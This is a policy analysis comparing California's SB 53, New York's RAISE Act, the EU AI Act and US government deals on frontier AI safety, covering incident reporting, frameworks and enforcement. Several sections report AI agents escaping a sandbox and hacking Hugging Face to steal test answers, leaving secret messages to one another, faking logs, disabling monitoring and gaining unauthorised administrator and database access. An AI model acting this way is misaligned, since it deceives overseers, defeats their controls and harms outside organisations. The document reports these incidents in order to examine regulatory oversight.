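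Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. For a smaller developer, the report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The Seoul pledge of 2024 set no deadline for such reports. If Google now released a model in California weeks before publishing its safety report, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it would probably break the law.

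The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines and administration.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that one has occurred |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
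| Whistleblowers | Protection for certain employees | No provision |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and share the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| First official summary of incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

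Both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's registration rule looks a little like licensing. A large developer must have a current statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Otherwise, it risks a fine of $1,000 a day. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the law lists no safety grounds for rejecting it.

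The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face one, though fines for several violations could add up.

California's whistleblower rule may give outsiders another source of information. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it protects people who warn regulators or their employer about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is covered. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found worrying logs would have to rely on general employment law, as would any employee in New York.

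### One duty with different contents

These laws are uniform rules, but each company writes much of what it must follow. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose one developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, while a competitor's framework promises only to consider such tests. If both companies release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken its framework. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the first company to adopt the competitor's weaker promise. WilmerHale's advice on voluntary commitments could similarly lead companies to promise less.

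In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group read the framework as requiring extra protection in that case against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI said it had complied, because the extra protection was necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and it believed this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

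California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced a finding on the complaint. The law excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework, so good faith would not have been a full defence if OpenAI had misread its own. However, a company that writes its framework vaguely can choose among more interpretations of it.

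A developer can also weaken its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither law lets an official reject the change. Either law would allow a revision like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

Supporters of this design reply that developers know far more about the technology than legislators, and that detailed standards could soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 is a way to collect evidence for later rules. The report acknowledges that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate and check what companies tell it. Its contributors know the field well,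 but some have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

Many developers had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so it is hard to show that the law has improved any of them. New York's legislature says in the RAISE Act that publishing frameworks was already industry practice, but that some developers gave inconsistent or insufficient information. The clearest change is that a large developer that ignores its framework now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity.

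### The escapes of summer 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent incident to test California's reporting rule. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety classifiers for a hacking test and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's summary of Hugging Face's statement.

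Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. KQED reported that the attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Reuters later linked OpenAI to an incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents had taken over a German website. Attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*), and European officials also began asking questions.

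California's Office of Emergency Services decided that OpenAI had not been required to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one involving the German website.

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its four categories:

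1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

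Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought each part of it was uncertain. The agents had broken out of their sandbox, but public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to bring out hacking skill, but probably not an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

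In late August, after Snow's testimony, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board. These findings make it much easier to argue that the models deceived their developer. They don't show conclusively whether catastrophic risk had increased, although an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control is close to what the definition describes. The state's reading was reasonable, but a court might read the fourth category more broadly.

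A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. The developer has to give the date of the event, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are confidential, so the public would have had to wait for an anonymised summary the next year.

The public learned more because OpenAI chose to talk, but OpenAI also limited what outside investigators could examine. It restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

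The public learned of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI through Bonta's lawsuit, not through the reporting rule. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them if nobody was hurt and the deception category did not apply.

### Repairing the reporting rule

On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to count as serious any conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls, which matters because a model can be dangerous without accessing anyone else's computers. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able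 to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

After an embarrassing summer, OpenAI had good reasons to ask for a broader rule. The rule would also bind its competitors, and a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up. These advantages to OpenAI don't make the proposal a bad one, and it would have exposed the company to more scrutiny than the law did in July.

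The existing laws partly cover unreleased models. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. But because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn about this incentive and propose minimum requirements for the assessments.

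They would also require companies to report loss of control and model theft even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological abilities. Officials would have the power to investigate and ask for more detail. To keep the burden reasonable, the changes would let a company dealing with an emergency send a brief notice first and a full report later. More incidents would be verifiable, at least by the state, and officials could share what they learned with federal agencies that have more expertise.

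New York may be able to act without a new statute. Its office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, although a company could argue that these powers don't allow the office to widen the definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature, but lawmakers would have to enact them. A spokesperson for Newsom defended SB 53 by saying it "was designed to be updated".

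### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public in the law's first eleven months, and New York's law has not taken effect. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed an incident report, because the reports are confidential and California's first summary of them is not due until January. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

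Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest thing to an enforcement case, but its title page cites only more general laws. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 overlaps with these claims, because it penalises a large developer for misleading the public about its framework or failing to follow it. A violation of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices in general. Bonta may have chosen the general laws because they let him ask a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits.

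The complaint also describes more serious incidents than the public had known about. It alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing health information, and that swarms of agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about unequal treatment deserves an answer, because Anthropic and Meta had incidents too and California does not appear to have sued them. The number of agents and the alleged obstruction give Bonta reasons to start with OpenAI. Even under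 a uniform rule, though, the attorney general chooses whom to sue, so favouritism is still possible. But a defendant gets a public complaint and a judge, and Anthropic had neither when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model the same summer, after the model reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the law may have encouraged the pause. But the attack a month earlier also gave OpenAI an obvious reason to pause, so the decision can't be confidently attributed to the law.

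### Paperwork and the patchwork

Critics on the safety side think the laws produce documents without making anyone safer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that SB 1047 would have led to mandatory audits and obliged companies to prevent losses of control. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would also have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was defending it while running for Congress, but he is right that an auditor with a legal mandate would not have needed OpenAI's permission to look at its safeguards. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets about opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

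A disclosure law can affect behaviour indirectly, because employees, investors and rivals can read a company's framework and point out when the company falls short of it, as the Midas Project did. That depends on the framework being specific and on outsiders being able to see what the company did. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, but not most of its losses of control.

Companies and federal officials more often complain about conflicting state rules. The conflict is modest for now because New York adopted California's thresholds and its definition of an incident. A developer can satisfy both states by preparing one framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours, though it will still deal with two agencies and pay New York a fee. The burden would grow if the states fixed their reporting rules differently. According to Mission Local, the California office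 says SB 53 is not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but New York's regulators might disagree.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws the administration found too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

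A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported by May that xAI and the Justice Department had sued Colorado, whose main AI law deals with discrimination by automated systems. No similar suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to be public. A challenger might argue that a state was regulating business outside its borders or forcing companies to speak. New York limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it answer the first argument in court.

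Congress has not overridden the state laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption have kept trying since, and several bills are still pending. In a statement opposing one proposed provision, California Attorney General Rob Bonta called state enforcement "critical" both for protecting people now and for "pioneering long-term solutions".

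California and New York can also each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then meet the federal standard instead. In New York, the developer would still have to send the state a copy of each report, and would violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard.

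## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets officials order a model off the market. California's and New York's laws do not, though both states can fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office.

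### Two levels of duty

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out four main duties for every company that provides a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. The company must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can ask to see, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

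Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
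- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

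The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. This is useful because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Officials are then deciding about one company's model, much as the director of the National Security Agency does under the American framework. But the European criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, are public. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

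These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left the duties largely unchanged. Its main changes include new prohibitions and later deadlines for many "high-risk" uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports a change that directly affects frontier developers: the AI Office alone now oversees an AI system when the same company made both the system and the model behind it. So OpenAI answers mainly to one European regulator for both ChatGPT and the underlying model, and can't seek a more lenient one in another EU country.

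### What signing the code gives a company

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

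Signing the code is voluntary. A signer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which the Commission and a board of the member states have confirmed as adequate. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way, which the Commission then assesses. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signers will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. But a signature doesn't prove compliance. Under the Act, a company is formally presumed to conform only if it follows official European technical standards, which will eventually replace the code.

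In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. These advantages do put pressure on a company, but it can read all the terms before deciding, and its legal duties are the same whether it signs or not. Developers deciding whether to join the secret White House framework had neither assurance.

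### From framework to incident report

The safety and security chapter turns the Act's added duties into a series of steps:

1. The developer writes a safety framework. It defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and the safeguards that each tier calls for. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, and the developer reviews the framework at least once a year.
2. The developer identifies the risks of a particular model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it must look for other risks too.
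3. It tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with its own tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.
4. Independent outside evaluators also test the model. The developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
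5. By the time of release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim version.
6. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

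As in California, each company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, but European officials see its full reasoning and can dispute it. Companies in Europe are also normally expected to use outside testers, while California's law only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

The European code lets officials check developers more thoroughly than California's law does, but it gives the public less information to check them with. Signers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas California requires large developers to publish the framework itself.

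### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signers of the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic signed too. Google agreed to sign but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

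xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. The company still has the Act's duties on copyright and transparency, but must show by other means that it fulfils them.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. In September 2026, Meta did sign the White House accord, which no regulator enforces.

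By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories. Some small firms had left, but no frontier developer had. Meta was still not on the list, and xAI had not signed the other chapters. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to work with the AI Office on the Act's separate transparency rules, which cover matters such as watermarks for AI-generated content. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Nvidia were not on the list either, but the Act applies to any general-purpose model they offer in the EU.

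### What the Commission can now do

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill to see their models, as CAISI does. In a wire report carried by KFGO in May, the Commission said that OpenAI had offered it access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had been friendly but were not at a stage where access could be discussed. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency instead. Agence Europe quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that requests for information and access would become mandatory in August.

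The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Limits and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Officials can demand documents and answers, and fine a company for false or incomplete ones | The request must state its purpose and legal basis |
| Evaluate a model | Officials or independent experts can test it | The AI Office must first consult the member states' board, and the access it demands must be appropriate to its purpose |
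| Require changes | The Commission can tell a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk | It can discuss the measures with the developer first |
| Restrict the market | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | The power covers the European market only |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The company can answer the preliminary findings and go to court |

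A company with €30 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €900 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Evaluators' access can go well beyond testing a finished product. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, that lets the Commission ask for source code, model weights and any level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't see which questions the evaluators ask. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it considers whether they have recently worked for the developer or its competitors, a check that the White House accord doesn't include for auditors.

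The same regulation gives a company access to the evidence in the file and at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures on initial evidence of a violation, before opening a formal case. It could therefore act against a dangerous model almost as quickly as the Commerce Department did against Fable 5, but it would have to issue a decision that the company could challenge in the EU's courts.

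One weakness of taking a model off the market is that the developer can say it has shut the model down and moved to another one, as Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Pandit would rather see officials require specific precautions, such as no internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

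The Commission first used its powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen later said the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

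The Commission then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. The regulator could now, for the first time, demand more than the companies chose to provide.

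On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission did not confirm this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No fine or market restriction against a frontier developer appears to be public.

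The Act has already produced incident reports that American law did not. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although California's office decided that the company did not have to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's escape that causes none of these could go unreported.

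The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the takeover of a German website by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories of security breach and serious harm. The law demands a prompt report. OpenAI did file one on the takeover, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Soares writes that the Commission has also admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A reporting duty backed by large fines therefore did not guarantee a report, though the power to impose those fines had not begun in May.

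### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market, and a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would have to deal with this exemption. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents.

The Commission told Soares that its rules for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The Act's text gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and to notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, which may be long before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

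The main reason for doubt came from Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. A company could also argue that the development duty covers products it later sells, not every experiment along the way.

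The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory. The agents attacked real organisations, but OpenAI had meant them to stay in a sandbox, so this exception may not help the Commission. The Commission may have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models the agents ran on, which OpenAI released to the public in the same month as the attack. The exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so it may not cover all of the testing of that model. It would still be a strong defence for the more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

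OpenAI and Anthropic could also point to the timing. Their duties already applied during the summer's incidents, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking them. If the courts accept the companies' arguments, the Commission will have strong powers over released models but few over the stage when these escapes happened. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient and worries more about whether the AI Office has the resources to use them.

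### Where companies can still bargain

Companies could first negotiate while the experts were drafting the code. The Act lets the AI Office invite every provider of a general-purpose model to take part, with support from academics and civil society. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which gave them better access than most critics. But the experts published three drafts before the final text, so outsiders could see what had changed and object. Outsiders had no such opportunity with the White House accord. Signers have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Its rules and membership are public, but a company that hasn't signed has no seat.

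The AI Office and developers continue to talk privately after the code is drafted. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office uses its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough. These dialogues offer one of the main advantages of a testing agreement, because a developer can ask early whether its tests are adequate and correct them before it breaks the law. But outsiders don't know what the AI Office accepts. It could approve a thin risk assessment from one developer and demand a thorough one from another, and the two companies might not find out.

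A dialogue can end in a bespoke deal. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks them or gave misleading information. This resembles the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, but the Commission has less freedom over the terms because they must address a systemic risk. It has no legal basis for a term like OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California or the US government's share of Nvidia's sales to China.

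Confidentiality makes all of this harder to check. The law protects trade secrets in the documents that companies submit. Model reports, information requests and incident reports are mostly private. As with CAISI's tests, secrecy is reasonable for sensitive details but not for basic facts, such as the date of an incident report.

The Commission also chooses whom to investigate. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test, and Meta had also reported an escape, but Bloomberg named only OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be good reasons for the difference, since Google's disclosure came later and OpenAI's incidents were larger. The August requests went to more than 30 companies, so the Commission has similar information from many developers, which should help it explain any difference in treatment. It has not yet had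 to do so publicly.

### Delay and burden

The Act became law in 2024, its duties on models began a year later, and the power to enforce them began a year after that. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from its Scientific Panel during the year before it could enforce the duties. The Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then CAISI had been testing models under voluntary agreements for well over a year.

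Defenders of the Act can reply that some oversight took place during the gap. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were putting it into practice, and that the AI Office received information from them and pressed them to improve. But the Commission is describing its own work, and it later found the voluntary documents insufficient, which suggests that cooperation had limits. A better reply is that most of the delay will not recur. The Commission can now demand access to the next dangerous model under existing law, whereas American officials must persuade the developer or find another source of pressure.

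The Commission may still be slow to act. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it had not opened a formal case, while the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models one day after Amazon's warning. The Commission's caution gives companies time to answer, which Anthropic did not get. But staff shortages may also contribute to the delay. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They will struggle to examine every major model closely, so the AI Office will probably depend on developers' own reports for most of them.

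The companies complain more about the burden of the rules. OpenAI, in its account of its work on the Act, asks for flexible and proportionate rules, and Meta and xAI have said more bluntly that parts of the European approach go too far. The Act's supporters can reply that the heaviest duties fall on a few advanced models and that leading developers were already writing safety frameworks and testing for dangerous abilities, though this reply is weaker for small developers.

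Lawmakers have also eased the burden through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses days before they were due to start. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from it, and others may now expect lobbying to delay the next deadline too. But the postponement was public, applied to every company covered by those rules, and did not extend to the duties on frontier models.

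## How deals and statutes treat new entrants

The EU's duties on frontier models apply to both small and large developers, but the position in the United States is very different. Suppose a two-year-old San Francisco company with $40 million in annual revenue has trained a closed model using 2 × 10^26 computing operations and wants to sell it in New York and Europe.

### One start-up under every regime

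The table shows where the start-up stands now, and where it would stand with $600 million in revenue.

| Regime | $40 million in revenue | $600 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | Basic report on each new model, incident reports, and protection for certain whistleblowers | Also a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, and possible penalties |
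| New York, from January 2027 | Basic report and incident reports | Also a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, registration, a share of the regulator's costs, and possible penalties |
| European Union | Every duty for models with systemic risk | The same |
| CAISI testing agreement | Possible if CAISI agrees | The same |
| White House framework | Voluntary, and only for models above a secret threshold | The same |
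| White House accord | No promises, and no part in revising them | The same, unless it signs |

The start-up's model exceeds California's compute threshold, so the company is a "frontier developer", but its revenue is too low to make it a "large" one. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the start-up's report to include details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. An employee could write most of the report in a day. The law doesn't require the start-up to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon. If it does run such tests, it can keep the results to itself, but it can't make misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

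Even these light duties are hard to enforce. The start-up must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, and the New York State Senate's text has the same gap. California's attorney general could perhaps use the state's general law against unlawful business practices instead, and an employee who suffered retaliation could sue.

The model is at 20 times the European threshold, and the duties don't depend on revenue. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* says the start-up may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, because the Commission expects companies to plan their computing in advance. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company 3% would be only $1.2 million, so the maximum is €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue. Investors will notice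 that figure, even though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and a small company is unlikely to face the maximum.

At $600 million in revenue, the start-up becomes a large developer in both states. It would have some warning, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. If it passed $500 million during 2027, the heavier duties would begin in January 2028. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a big company that bought control of the start-up could trigger those duties even if the start-up's own sales stayed at $40 million.

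It is less clear whether the start-up could get a testing agreement. Nothing public rules it out, but CAISI's five known agreements are all with leading companies, and CAISI does not appear to have published criteria for choosing partners or a way to apply. The start-up could write and ask, but CAISI has a small budget, so its staff may reasonably test the most capable models first. Without an agreement, the start-up would not get the kind of expert attack that exposed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and it couldn't tell cautious customers that the government has tested its model.

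By staying outside the White House accord, the start-up avoids paying for an auditor and the risk of breaking a public promise. But the six signers have agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and the accord anticipates that its steps may become law. After the companies signed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that developers were "moving together as one", Duball reported. That coordination is reassuring if the danger is a race to cut corners, but less so for a small competitor that may later have to follow whatever standard the six agree on.

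### The "Chokepoint State"

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay from June 2026, gives the strongest version of the worry about deals. Its central idea comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how a powerful state can control others' access to an important point in a network. The essay argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs this way, controlling the points through which goods, money and information must pass and using that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

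The essay applies this to the June executive order. By its account, officials use a secret test to decide which models the order covers. Then the government and the developer choose the trusted partners who get the model early, for as long as they like. The essay argues that leading developers go along because the government's approval makes them look responsible and keeps competitors out.

A start-up could lose in two ways. As a developer, it might have no say over the rules or over which partners get early access to models. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that only developers who join the framework can help select those partners. As a customer, the start-up might not be selected for early access. A software security company with early access to the best hacking model can find flaws in its clients' systems that a competitor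 without it will miss.

The releases that followed in June and July partly test the argument. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said they couldn't share details of how officials were approving the organisations that got GPT-5.6 first. This is the secretive process predicted in the essay. But outsiders can't tell whether those organisations were political allies, large incumbents or simply good at fixing software.

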